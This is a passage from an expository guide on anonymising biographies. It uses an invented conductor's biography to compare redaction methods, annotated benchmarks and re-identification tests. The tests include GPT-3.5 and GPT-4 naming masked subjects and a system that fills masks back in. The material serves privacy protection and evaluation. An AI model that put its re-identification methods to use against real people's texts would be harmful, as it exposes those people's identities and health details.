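*Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2022) took P from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Distant supervision means training a model on labels that a program derives from an existing database, so nobody has to mark up texts by hand.

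The researchers first turned Wikidata into an index of 22 million terms, each with a list of the people connected to it. A program then looked up the terms in each biography and chose masks with k = 5. It masked any term connected to fewer than five people, then checked pairs of the remaining terms, then larger combinations. Whenever a combination fitted at least one person but fewer than five, the program masked its rarest term and restarted the check.

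Suppose that the index contains these invented figures for Marr's biography, and that it treats "conducted" as a variant of "conductor":

| Term | People connected to it |
|---|---|
| Ilse Marr | 1 |
| Jonas Reed | 3 |
| Tarvik Chamber Orchestra | 14 |
| Tarvik | 260 |
| conducted | 8,000 |
| 1961 | 50,000 |

The program masks "Ilse Marr" and "Jonas Reed" at once. Among the pairs, "Tarvik Chamber Orchestra" and "conducted" fit only four people, so the orchestra's name goes. "Tarvik", "conducted" and "1961" together fit one person, so the town goes. "Conducted" and "1961" still fit 90 people, and the program stops:

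> [blank], born in [blank] in 1961, conducted the [blank] from 1994 to 2011. She studied under [blank], left her post after treatment for epilepsy, and now teaches at the town's music school.

This approach keeps the three years that the NER redactor removed, but it makes the text seem safer than it is. The index shows 90 matching people because it holds no dates of employment. Anyone with a list of conductors who served from 1994 to 2011 can narrow the 90 to very few, perhaps one.

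The program acts on a combination of details only if it fits at least one person in Wikidata but fewer than five. It would mask "epilepsy" in a conductor's biography if Wikidata listed two conductors with epilepsy, but not if it listed none. A gap in the database can therefore leave the illness unmasked, just as if Wikidata listed five or more such conductors.

Most people in an archive of local musicians will not be in Wikidata. The researchers trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the automatically masked biographies so that it could choose masks in texts about such people. The model imitates the program's choices without counting anybody, so its output has no value of k.

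In one of the researchers' examples, the two approaches masked different details about a Canadian electropop musician from Winnipeg who lives in Montreal. The NER redactor masked her name, her nationality and both cities but left "electropop musician". The trained model masked her name, "electropop" and "from Winnipeg", but still showed that she was a Canadian musician living in Montreal. The researchers judged that these remaining details did not identify her, as long as the searcher ignored Wikipedia and related pages. The model also masked some harmless words because they were rare in Wikidata.

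### Masking until a model loses the person

Morris and colleagues replaced the database lookup with a network trained to re-identify people. During training they hid a random share of the words in each biography, so that the network learned to make use of whatever was left. To redact a new text, the method needs the profile of the person it is about, and proceeds as follows:

1. It hides each word in turn and records how far this lowers the probability that the network gives to the right profile.
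2. It masks the word with the greatest effect.
3. It repeats both steps until the right profile is no longer among the network's K best guesses.

The method catches clues that any list of entity types would miss. In a biography of an American musician, it masked "an" as well as "American", since "an" hints at the word that follows. In a biography of a female fencer, it masked "She" and "women's", after which the network's best guess at the subject was a man.

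It also prevents more re-identification than NER when both mask a similar share of the words. With 24% of the words masked, the researchers' networks re-identified 23% of the biographies, compared with 80% when NER masked a similar share. Masking 36% of the words lowered the rate to 4%, and masking 44% lowered it to zero. At 44%, Marr's biography would lose about 16 of its 36 words.

In Marr's biography, the method might well mask "She" or "conducted", which NER never masks. It would probably leave "epilepsy", because fact boxes about musicians rarely mention illnesses and the word would do little to identify her profile. Reed's name could stay unmasked for the same reason if Marr's profile does not mention her teacher. The method protects the person whose profile it holds, but Reed is also a data subject, so the owner would have to mask other people's names separately.

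Provincial musicians seldom have profiles, so to use the method the owner would have to compile them, gathering more personal data to remove some. A low rank is also a weaker guarantee than k-anonymity, because it shows only that one network ranked other candidates higher, and another network may still identify the person. When the researchers masked biographies with one network and K = 1, a differently built network still re-identified 60.5% of them. Morris and colleagues add that the result depends on who else is in the dataset, since the same text needs fewer masks when the dataset includes more people.

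### Sorting risky details from harmless ones

Both of these methods choose words and judge their risk in one step. Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues separated the two in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023). They first trained a recogniser to find every personal detail, including ones that are not names. To make the training data, they collected all the values recorded in Wikidata under 240 properties, such as "position held", "religion or worldview" and "manner of death". A program then marked those values, along with ordinary named entities, in 5,000 documents. Unlike a standard recogniser, the resulting one marks "architect" as a personal detail. In Marr's biography it would probably mark "conducted" and "epilepsy".

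Masking everything the recogniser finds would leave little of a biography, so the researchers tested five indicators of which details carry a real risk:

- *Predictability.* A language model tries to predict the hidden detail from the rest of the text. "Tarvik" is almost impossible to predict and therefore informative, whereas "school" after "music" is easy. A small classifier turns the probabilities, together with the type of detail, into a decision.
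- *Predictability and wording.* A larger classifier also takes into account the words of the detail itself.
- *Perturbation.* The program hides one detail and checks whether another becomes harder to predict. In a biography of a television producer, "American" went from almost certain to fairly unlikely once "television producer" was hidden, so the profession gave away information about the nationality.
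- *Imitation of human judges.* A language model learns from biographies in which people have decided what to mask, and it reads each detail in context.
- *Web search.* The program searches for the detail and for the person's name. If the two searches return a page in common, the detail is risky.

The perturbation indicator masked nearly everything, and the web search masked very little. The researchers searched for each detail separately and looked only at the first twenty results. A search for "Tarvik Chamber Orchestra" would probably lead to a page about Marr, but a search for "epilepsy" or "music school" would not, although a combined search might. Unsurprisingly, the indicators trained on human decisions came closest to human judges' choices.

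Those decisions are biased in a way that matters for Marr. In the 553 Wikipedia biographies that Papadopoulou and colleagues had people annotate, the annotators masked 99% of personal names and 84% of dates, but only 27% of the details in the group that includes job titles, nationalities, education and health. They were asked to conceal the person's identity, which a common illness does little to reveal. An indicator trained on their decisions will tend to leave "epilepsy" unmasked.

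None of these methods removes a detail because it is sensitive, so an owner that wants to keep diagnoses, religious beliefs or sexual orientation out of the corpus needs a separate rule. That rule removes a few words from each biography and reduces the harm if somebody recognises the subject anyway, as Marr's colleagues may.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

The methods described so far delete words and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Staab and colleagues instead use one language model to rewrite the text and another to attack it. The attacking model guesses personal attributes of the writer from the text and explains which clues it used. The rewriting model uses these guesses and explanations to change the passages that contain the clues. The attacking model then reads the new version without seeing earlier ones. The loop ends when the attacking model can infer nothing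 more or when the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

They tested this on the comments of 426 Reddit users, with eight attributes to hide: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4, acting as the final attacker, guessed 87% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66% after Azure had masked them. After three rounds of the loop it guessed 45%, and after five rounds 42%. GPT-4 achieved less after five rounds of rewriting without the attacker's explanations than after two rounds with them. In a study with 50 participants, readers found the rewritten comments far more readable than the masked ones. Each round cost less than 3.5 US cents per comment. At that rate, a round would cost less than $35 for a thousand biographies and less than $350,000 for ten million.

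Rewriting Marr's biography in this way might produce something like this:

> A musician from a small town led an ensemble there for many years, stopped after treatment for epilepsy and now teaches.

The loop has removed her sex and her exact profession, which any NER redactor would leave in. It does not specifically target her epilepsy, because health is not one of the eight attributes.

Hiding attributes also differs from hiding an identity. The 2026 paper *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* describes several directions in later work, including methods that protect both privacy and usefulness, give the attacker false attributes, or replace details with vaguer true ones.

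Yang and colleagues, who belong to the first group, worked directly on biographies. Their system, RUPTA, prompts an attacking model for its best guesses at the person's name. If the right name is among them, the model lists the clues that led to it, and a second model edits the text. Once the name is no longer among the guesses, the system restores or sharpens details that a later task needs, as long as the name stays hidden. In their test, that task was identifying the person's occupation. After RUPTA's edits, the attacker could still name 53% of the celebrities, about the same as after the loop of Staab and colleagues, compared with 78% after masking by Azure. A classifier recognised the right occupation in 96% of RUPTA's versions and 92% of those from the other two methods.

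*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) automates writing the instructions that tell a model how to anonymise. A program tests an instruction on 111 example texts, scores the results for privacy and usefulness, and has a language model propose a better instruction, using at most 1,500 model calls. On the same kind of biographies, with an attacker allowed three guesses at the name, the open model Gemma-3-27B hid 78% of the people and left every occupation recognisable. Staab and colleagues' loop hid the same share when it ran on the much larger GPT-5, but made 8% of the occupations unrecognisable. A model that runs on the owner's own computers is useful here because sending unmasked biographies to an outside company is itself a disclosure of personal data.

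These tests used famous people, whom language models know from their training. An attacking model that had never heard of Marr could not identify her once the first edit had removed her name, so RUPTA would treat the privacy goal as met. The text could still contain the orchestra, the town and the dates, which would be enough to find her with one web search.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, address this gap with a system called AURA. A model with web search first reads the text and adds other identifying details to the list of eight attributes from Staab and colleagues. For Marr it might add the orchestra and the years she led it. AURA then runs the rewriting loop against the longer list and turns every passage the loop changed into a blank. It generates several sets of replacements for the blanks, leaving the rest of the text as it was. It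 picks the set that reveals the least, breaking ties in favour of the set that keeps more of the useful content.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 interview transcripts in which an earlier attack had already identified the speaker. Three attacking models with web search then tried again on the treated versions:

| Method | Speakers found again, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (NER) | 26 to 40 | 96% |
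| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA with the longer list | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76% |

When AURA used only the original eight attributes and the same model as the loop, it protected people about as well as the loop did. Most of the gain therefore came from the longer list of attributes, which suggests that finding the right details matters more than clever rewriting. Asking a model once to anonymise a transcript left 11 to 33 speakers identifiable. Of the two instructions tested, the longer one, which also told the model what to preserve, did worse. Li and colleagues state that AURA offers no formal guarantee, such as k-anonymity, and that stronger attackers may find what the three tested missed.

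### Labels, vaguer words or false details

Whichever method chooses the details, the owner still has to decide what goes into the gaps. For Marr's biography the options look like this:

| Detail | Label | Vaguer true wording | Plausible false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marr | [PERSON 1] | a musician | Edda Volm |
| Tarvik | [PLACE] | a small town | Ostrel |
| 1961 | [YEAR] | the early 1960s | 1958 |
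| Tarvik Chamber Orchestra | [ORGANISATION] | a chamber orchestra | Ostrel Sinfonietta |
| 1994 to 2011 | [YEAR] to [YEAR] | for over fifteen years | 1990 to 2006 |
| epilepsy | [ILLNESS] | a medical condition | asthma |

A label is accurate and reveals little, but it keeps almost nothing of the original meaning. Even blanks can reveal information if the redactor uses one for each word. Morris and colleagues give the example of an ice hockey player whose team appears as three blanks, which rules out every team with a two-word name. Using a single label for the whole name avoids this.

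Generalisation keeps more of the meaning, but deciding how vague to be is difficult. In *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose five replacements for each detail, from the most specific to the most general. The same model is then given the edited document and makes five guesses at the original wording. The system uses the most specific replacement for which every guess is wrong, or a label if there is none. In their illustration, the model could still guess "Catholic" from "Christian", so the system chose "Monotheist".

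They tried this on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, where people had already marked the details to protect. The system could use the most specific replacement for 53% of the details and had to fall back on a label for about 22%. By the researchers' measure of preserved meaning, deleting the details kept 78% of a document's content, labels kept 85%, and the most specific replacements kept 92%. Their system fell between the last two. Its re-identification risk, which they estimated with a small trained model, was less than one percentage point higher than after deletion. Proposing replacements for 127 rulings took three hours on a single graphics card, and testing them took fifteen to twenty times as long. As with RUPTA, the test is weakest for obscure subjects. A model with no information about the Tarvik Chamber Orchestra cannot guess it from "a small-town chamber orchestra",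 but any local reader can.

Replacing personal details with false ones produces the most natural text. Presidio can do this by sending a language model a text with labels in place of the names and asking it to fill the gaps, so the model never receives the original names. Pilán and colleagues found that such replacements confused their re-identification model and kept more of the documents' meaning than labels did. Plausible replacements may also draw less attention than labels, which show that the text contained something sensitive.

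The resulting text, however, is no longer true of its subject. The redactor invented the name Edda Volm, but if a real person has that name, readers could take the biography to be about her. Pilán and colleagues keep labels for personal names partly for this reason. A colleague who recognises Marr despite the changes might also believe the false statements that she had asthma and left in 2006. If the text is still personal data, such statements are hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

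Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022) object on practical grounds that a clinical report is of little use to doctors if nobody can be sure its symptoms and treatment belong to a real patient, and that a court ruling must keep its wording. For a language model, the damage depends on what it is meant to learn. Invented names and dates do no harm to a model that only needs to learn how biographies are written, but they would teach false facts to a model meant to learn about musicians.

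False details can also make a text less suitable for the owner's intended use. Yang and colleagues tested IncogniText, a system that rewrites texts with invented attributes to mislead an attacker. On the celebrity biographies, it had the lowest occupation accuracy of any method, at 88%. On Reddit comments, accuracy fell from 58% for the original text to 13%. Staab and colleagues' loop, which does not deliberately insert false details, fell to 21% on the same comments, so most of the loss came from heavy rewriting and only part from the false details.

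Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to the choice of words, which mathematically limits how much the output reveals. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the strictest setting left no speaker identifiable but preserved none of the useful content. Weaker settings kept up to 59% of the content, but attackers could identify as many as 13 of the 53 speakers.

For a biography collection, the most defensible mixture is probably numbered labels for names, true but vaguer wording for places, dates and organisations, and a separate rule for sensitive facts. Marr's text would then read:

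> [PERSON 1], born in a small town in the early 1960s, conducted a chamber orchestra for over fifteen years. She studied under [PERSON 2], left her post after medical treatment, and now teaches music.

A former player may still recognise her in this version, but would no longer learn about the epilepsy from it.

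## Measuring redaction against human annotators

An owner who has run a redactor over thousands of biographies cannot read them all to see what it missed. The usual first check is to run the redactor on a smaller set of texts in which people have already marked everything that should be masked, and to compare its masks with theirs.

### Two sets of annotated texts

Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) built *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The judgments recount people's lives in detail, and the court publishes them with the applicants' names. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo spent about 800 hours annotating the parts that set out the facts.

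Each student received a text and the name of one person to protect. The student marked all personal information, not only names, and labelled each item as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier to mask, or a detail that could safely stay. Students also flagged sensitive matters such as health and religion, and linked different wordings for the same thing, such as "John Smith" and "Mr Smith". For 43% of the annotations, another student then checked the masked version and, when in doubt, searched the web for the person. Software had pre-marked likely details to save time, and the students corrected or added about 24% of the final set.

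The students had to assume an attacker who knew anything typically found on the web, except the judgment itself. Without that exception the task would have been pointless, because anyone could search for a phrase from the masked text and find the original.

Papadopoulou and colleagues had four law students and a language-technology researcher annotate 553 Wikipedia biographies under similar guidelines. These texts average four sentences, so they are much closer in length to Ilse Marr's biography than a court judgment is.

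| | Court cases | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,268 | 553 |
| Marked details | 155,006 | 11,217 |
| Direct identifiers | 4% | 14% |
| Quasi-identifiers to mask | 63% | 56% |
| Safe to leave | 32% | 30% |

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the details marked by human annotators that the redactor also masked. Precision is the share of the redactor's masks that the annotators agreed with. Low recall means identifying details remain, and low precision means the redactor masked harmless text.

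A single recall figure can hide the worst failures, because direct identifiers are so rare. According to *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026), the annotations in the benchmark's test portion contain 1,612 direct identifiers and 19,197 quasi-identifiers. A redactor that masked every quasi-identifier and left every direct identifier in place would still reach a combined recall of 92%. Pilán and colleagues therefore calculate recall separately for each kind:

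R(direct) = Σ p(e) ÷ N(direct)

R(quasi) = Σ p(e) ÷ N(quasi)

N is the number of identifiers of that kind that the annotators marked, and the sum runs over the same identifiers. A name marked by three annotators counts three times, so identifiers that more annotators marked have more weight. p(e) is 1 if the redactor masked every mention of identifier e in the text, and 0 otherwise.

The rule for p(e) is all-or-nothing because a reader needs only one unmasked mention to find the name. If a biography names Marr four times and the redactor masks three of the mentions, the reader still sees who it is about. The redactor would score 75% if mentions were counted individually, but it scores zero for Marr under p(e). Because of this rule, the students also had to link "John Smith" to "Mr Smith". They did not link pronouns, which reveal at most the person's sex.

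The precision measure gives more weight to masks that destroy more information:

WP = Σ c(t) · I(t) ÷ Σ I(t), with I(t) = −log Pr(t)

Both sums run over every word t that the redactor masked, and c(t) is the share of annotators who also masked it. Pr(t) is the probability that the language model BERT assigns to the original word, given the text with all the masked words blanked out. A word that the model can easily guess contains little information, so masking it unnecessarily lowers the score much less than unnecessarily masking a rare word.

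Suppose two annotators mark Marr's biography, and the redactor masks her name, Reed's name, the town, the orchestra and the three years. Both annotators label "Ilse Marr" a direct identifier, so recall on direct identifiers is 100%. One annotator marks five of the other six masked items as quasi-identifiers, all but her birth year. The other marks all six, plus "conducted" and "music school". The redactor masked 5 of the first annotator's 5 quasi-identifiers and 6 of the second's 8, so recall on quasi-identifiers is 11 out of 13, or 85%.

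The masks cover 11 words. The first annotator marked all of them except "1961" and the second marked all 11, so if every word were equally informative, precision would be 21 out of 22, or 95%. If "1961" were twice as informative as any other word, precision would fall to 92%. Neither annotator marked "epilepsy", so the redactor is not penalised for leaving it in the text.

### Scores from 2022 and 2023

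Pilán and colleagues tested three systems: Presidio; a general named-entity recogniser built on RoBERTa; and Longformer, a language model for long documents that they trained on 1,014 of the annotated court cases. During training, they penalised a missed word ten times as heavily as an unnecessary mask.

| Redactor | Tested on | Recall, direct | Recall, quasi | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
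| Presidio | Court cases | 46% | 76% | 79% |
| RoBERTa recogniser | Court cases | 94% | 87% | 52% |
| Trained Longformer | Court cases | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| RoBERTa recogniser | Biographies | 81% | 80% | 84% |
| Trained Longformer | Biographies | 99.9% | 92% | 77% |

Presidio's recall over all identifiers was 71%. It masked the applicants' names but missed every case number, which anyone can look up to find the applicant. A shelf number left at the end of Marr's biography might likewise identify Marr to a reader who can consult the archive's catalogue. The RoBERTa recogniser caught most case numbers, but only because they looked like large numbers, one of the general categories it was built to find.

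Longformer missed almost no direct identifiers in the 553 biographies, although its training for this task included no biographies. The model that Papadopoulou and colleagues trained on masks chosen with the help of Wikidata found 90% of the direct identifiers and 77% of the quasi-identifiers in the same texts. Training on human decisions about another kind of document thus worked better than training on automatic decisions about biographies.

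In a 2023 study, Papadopoulou and colleagues used 100 of the biographies to test separately how well their system found personal details and how well it decided which to mask. Their recogniser missed 12% of the direct identifiers, so no later step could mask them. When the researchers instead supplied the details that people had marked, and masked each one that at least three of their five risk indicators flagged, recall reached 100% for direct identifiers and 96% for quasi-identifiers. The risk of leaving names unmasked therefore came mostly from failing to find them.

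### Scores from 2026

Those results are three or four years old, and large language models have since raised recall on the court cases to nearly 100%. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared redactors on 144 of the cases. Longformer masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted only to find and replace certain types of detail, masked every direct identifier and 99% of the quasi-identifiers.

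How much a redactor removes depends on its instruction as well as the model. Loiseau and colleagues measured the share of stretches of text marked by annotators that a redactor removed, which is a more lenient test than requiring it to remove every mention of a detail. The open model Qwen3-30B removed 36% of them with a one-line instruction and 92% with one that the researchers' program had refined. GPT-5 removed 99% with an instruction the researchers wrote for the task. An owner who quotes a published score therefore needs to use the same model and instruction.

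Results vary more on other kinds of text. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model missed 22.3% of personal names in unfamiliar data, while spaCy, a free conventional recogniser, found 95.1%. Presidio's performance depends heavily on the type of detail. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large document collection, it found US social security numbers in 97% of the documents that contained them, compared with 70% for Microsoft's Azure service. The audit covered eleven sensitive types, seven of which none of the four tools tested could detect. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%.

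None of these tools was tested on biographies of provincial musicians. An owner who wants a score for its own collection has to pay people to annotate a sample. The Oslo students took 22 minutes to annotate each court case, including the checks, and a four-sentence biography should take much less time.

### One missed mention

A long biography may name its subject twenty times. If a redactor has a 98% chance of catching each mention, independently of the others, its chance of catching all twenty is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of such biographies would still contain the name, and a collection of 10,000 would expose about 3,300 people.

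| Chance of catching one mention | 1 mention | 5 mentions | 20 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To leave no more than one in a hundred of the twenty-mention biographies exposed, the redactor would have to catch 99.95% of mentions.

Real errors are not independent. A redactor that detects "Marr" in one sentence will probably detect it in the next, and one that mistakes an unusual surname for an ordinary word may do so throughout the text. In the extreme case, the redactor catches either all twenty mentions or none, and 98% of the biographies have every mention removed. The true figure will usually lie between 67% and 98%. *RAT-Bench* (2026), another comparison of anonymisation tools, describes partial failures, in which tools remove some mentions of a name and leave others.

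Clustered errors also put some people at more risk than others. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested models on names that could also refer to something else, such as a place, a mineral or a syndrome. GPT-5 mini's recall was 58% for one kind of name and over 99% for another. A musician with an ambiguous surname could face a far higher risk than average.

A simple second pass can prevent many of these leaks. Once the redactor has found "Ilse Marr", a program can mask every other "Ilse" and "Marr" in the same biography, so the name survives only if the redactor missed it everywhere. The search will not catch nicknames or misspellings, and if the conductor's surname were Baker, it would also mask the ordinary word "baker".

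### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree about what to mask, which limits how much a score can mean. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the choice between direct identifier, quasi-identifier and no mask, kappa was 0.46 on the court cases and 0.44 on the 20 biographies that two people annotated. Kappa rises to about 0.8 when it is calculated per character instead of per marked stretch of text, mainly because the annotators agree about the text that nobody marked.

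In the biographies, 64 of the 74 disagreements between annotators were about whether a detail was a quasi-identifier or could stay, and the other 10 were about whether it was a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier. No annotator left unmasked a detail that another had marked as a direct identifier, so recall on direct identifiers is more trustworthy than recall on quasi-identifiers. Agreement also varies with the subject matter. In the clinical texts of *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), it was 0.86 for details of medical facilities and staff but 0.33 for socio-economic and criminal history, on a scale where 1 means that the annotators' marks always overlap. Biographies contain many details of the second kind, though the 0.33 rests on only 14 cases.

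Annotators can legitimately disagree, because there is often more than one way to hide a person's identity. If Marr's town and her dates identify her only in combination, masking either is enough. Pilán and colleagues therefore kept every annotator's choices rather than merging them. Most of the biographies have only one annotator, however, so a redactor is penalised for choosing a different but equally safe solution. Papadopoulou and colleagues found this with the electropop musician from Winnipeg, whose identity their model had hidden with masks that the annotator did not choose. They also found that annotators tended to mask more than necessary, especially names in longer texts, which makes some cautious redactors score better than they should.

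Annotators can also miss a revealing combination of details. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) consists of messages in which two to four harmless details together reveal something private. In one example, a guest asks for a juice box by the bed, a cold fridge and the carbohydrate content of meals, which suggests diabetes. Human reviewers rarely spotted such combinations without help. If the annotators of a test set overlook a combination, a redactor can leave it in place and still get a perfect score.

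### What a score shows in law

Recall and precision measure how closely a redactor agrees with annotators, whereas the GDPR's test is whether someone can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. A perfect score therefore does not establish that the text is anonymous. The press release in *OC v Commission* contained no direct identifiers, yet the researcher it described was still identifiable.

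The annotators' assumptions also differ from the legal ones. They disregarded the published judgment, but an owner cannot disregard the original biographies if they are online. They considered what a stranger could learn from the web, whereas Marr's former players rely on their memories. They also protected one person per text and masked other people's details only where these pointed to that person. Leaving Jonas Reed's name in a biography of Marr might therefore not lower a redactor's score, although he is a data subject too.

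A low score on direct identifiers is more conclusive than a low score on quasi-identifiers. If a living person's full name remains in a biography, the text is personal data, even if the collection's average score is high. A remaining quasi-identifier may not reveal the person, because the redactor may have hidden them in another way.

Scores are still useful for choosing between redactors, for finding the types of detail that a tool misses, and as part of the testing records that the EDPB expects a controller to keep. Even high scores are weak evidence of anonymity. Oh and colleagues report that a language model could still infer about two thirds of the personal details from the court cases in which Longformer had masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers. Critics of recall cited in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) therefore propose measuring the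 remaining risk by trying to re-identify the people in the masked texts.

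## Testing whether people can still be identified

A re-identification test measures how many people an attacker can name from masked texts about them. The attacker may be a paid participant, a language model, or a program that compares the texts with a list of candidates.

A successful attack on a masked biography proves that someone can identify the person. If the attack fails, another attacker might still succeed, so the value of the result depends on how the tester designed the attack.

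### Designing the test

The tester has to know who each text is about to tell a correct name from a plausible wrong one. The owner of a biography collection can check names against the originals. Researchers often can't, because people who want to stay anonymous do not publish their identities. Most researchers either start with people who have identified themselves and remove the identifying details from their texts, or generate new texts about real people.

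The tester also has to state what the attacker knows and how many guesses the attacker is allowed. A musician with a list of former conductors may immediately identify the subject of a masked biography when a stranger with a language model cannot. The length of the list also matters, because picking Marr out of ten names is much easier than picking her out of ten thousand.

Running the attack with and without web search shows where the attacker gets its information. If the model identifies Marr without searching, it must have learned about her in training, and taking web pages down will not change that. If it needs to search, the risk depends on what is online and may rise when somebody uploads, for example, an old concert programme.

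An attacker that always gives a name will often be wrong, so the tester should record how confident it was in each answer. Researchers then report recall, the share of people in the test whom the attacker named correctly, and precision, the share of the attacker's names that were right. Counting only confident answers usually lowers recall and raises precision. When applied to masks, the same terms describe agreement with annotators.

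The last requirement is a baseline for what an attacker could guess without reading the text. If everyone knows that a corpus covers forty conductors, random guessing will correctly name about one subject in forty. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), an early study of language models as attackers, compared the models with baselines, including a program that paired common English first names and surnames. Some of the models did worse than the baselines.

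An attack can do damage without producing a name. In *RAT-Bench*, the attacker tries to infer identifiers one after another from the masked text. If it infers a direct identifier, the risk score is 1. Otherwise the score depends on the indirect identifiers it has recovered. This scoring suits obscure subjects, because an attacker may narrow the candidates to a handful of people without being able to tell which one is right.

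### Human readers and early language models

In *Textwash*, Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022) introduced an open-source redactor and tested it on human readers, following the British idea of a "motivated intruder". They had 401 people each write short, Wikipedia-style introductions to a celebrity, a lesser-known person with a Wikipedia page, and an invented person. They avoided real Wikipedia text because a reader could have found the article by searching for the surviving sentences. The redactor replaced names, places, dates, occupations, pronouns and other details with labels, and 366 new participants tried to name the subjects.

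The readers identified 18.25% of the celebrity descriptions, 2.01% of those about lesser-known people and 1.01% of those about invented people. The rate for invented people is a baseline, because nobody can look them up. A reader could be credited with identifying one only if the redactor had left the name in or the researchers' matching rule, which allowed for misspellings, had accepted a wrong answer. The rate for lesser-known people was one percentage point above that baseline.

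A second study used 1,080 descriptions of twenty celebrities, and its 222 readers identified the person in 26.39% of them. The rate ranged from 5% for Judi Dench to 55% for David Beckham. Rates also varied between descriptions of the same person. In the first study, readers always recognised Ed Sheeran from a text that mentioned his ginger hair, and never from one that mostly listed facts about his career. One reader recognised Kate Middleton from mentions of a famous sister and an illness in pregnancy, although the redactor had masked the name of the illness.

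Kleinberg and colleagues also looked for a quick way to spot risky texts. Descriptions whose subjects could be identified had slightly less of their text masked, 21.5% against 22.9%. The researchers found no significant difference in how rare the remaining words were or how well a language model could predict them. An owner therefore cannot expect simple word statistics to pick out the risky biographies.

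In *Man vs the machine*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) gave the same 1,080 redacted descriptions to GPT-3.5, which had no web access. It correctly named the subjects of 784 (72.6%), nearly three times the human rate. A second guess at the ones it had missed raised the figure to 79.7%. From its wrong answers, the researchers also found eight descriptions that were attributed to the wrong celebrity in the original dataset. When GPT-3.5 redacted the texts itself, it could still name the subjects of 68.3% of them.

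The test made identification easier because the model had the information that every subject was a celebrity. Like the tests of RUPTA on celebrities, it shows little about the risk to someone as obscure as Marr.

Nyffenegger and colleagues tested a wider range of people. They took 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, masked only the subject's name, and allowed each model five guesses after reading the first 1,000 characters. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of them, GPT-3.5 for 52% and the best openly available models for 37%. This is a lenient measure, since "Max Orwell" would count as correct for George Orwell. The researchers also paraphrased the biographies to check whether the models were only recognising familiar sentences. Five of the better open models averaged 35% on the original wording and 33% on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing does little to prevent identification by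 a model trained on information about the person.

The same researchers ran models on 7,673 anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court, which alone knew the answers, checked the guesses and found only one correct. They ran GPT-4 on only 50 of the rulings, and it replied that the person was not in the text, so the experiment shows little about its ability to identify people.

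The researchers also tested the models on seven rulings whose subjects they had traced by hand through newspaper reports. Without those reports, the models named none of the subjects. With a search tool that found the relevant articles, GPT-4 gave all or part of the correct name in five of the seven cases. The models had failed earlier because they lacked information that a web search can supply.

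### Filling the masks back in

An attacker can also try to restore the missing words. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a system that does this. A search program selects the hundred documents that best match the masked text. A second program cuts them into passages and ranks these for each mask, and a language model proposes the missing words. The system fills the masks one at a time, keeping its earlier guesses in the text as it goes.

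In Marr's biography, the system might guess the orchestra from an article about women conductors, then use the orchestra to guess the town. Each correct guess makes the next one easier, but a wrong guess can lead to more errors.

The researchers tried the system on 298 Wikipedia biographies in which an ordinary recogniser had masked every name, place, date and similar detail, and on 127 human-masked rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They varied what the attacker could consult:

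| Documents available to the attacker | Masks restored exactly, biographies | Masks restored exactly, court cases | Right person among ten guesses, court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 32.3% |
| General background | 7.6% | 11.3% | 31.5% |
| Background and the other originals | 9.6% | 14.3% | 29.1% |
| Everything, including the original | 80.1% | 66.0% | 61.4% |

For the biographies, the general background was the 4.7 million English Wikipedia articles that are not biographies. Adding about two million biographies of other people made little difference, but adding the subject's own biography raised the share of masks restored eightfold. Masking leaves the rest of the wording intact, so the search program can easily find the original.

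The last column shows how often the right person was among the ten that a separate program picked as likeliest from the 127 in the test. Random guessing would succeed 8% of the time, but the program succeeded in 28.3% of cases with all the masks still in place. Compared with that baseline, filling in the masks added at most about four percentage points until the original became available.

Pilán and colleagues, in their work on truthful replacements, consider it unrealistic to assume an attacker who has the whole original corpus, because someone with the originals has no reason to re-identify the masked copies. This objection is fair when the originals are confidential but weaker for biographies from the web, because a reader may see the masked text first and find the original by searching for its wording. The masked copy can also contain details that the public version lacks. If Marr's public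 biography leaves out her epilepsy and the archive's masked copy includes it, matching the two reveals her condition.

Charpentier and Lison used models that are small by current standards, the main one with 335 million parameters, so the low success rates they found without the original text may underestimate what a present-day attacker could restore. The rates could also be too high, because Wikipedia and the court publish the unmasked texts and the models may have been trained on them. The researchers expect a lower success rate for documents with no public original.

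### Matching against a list of candidates

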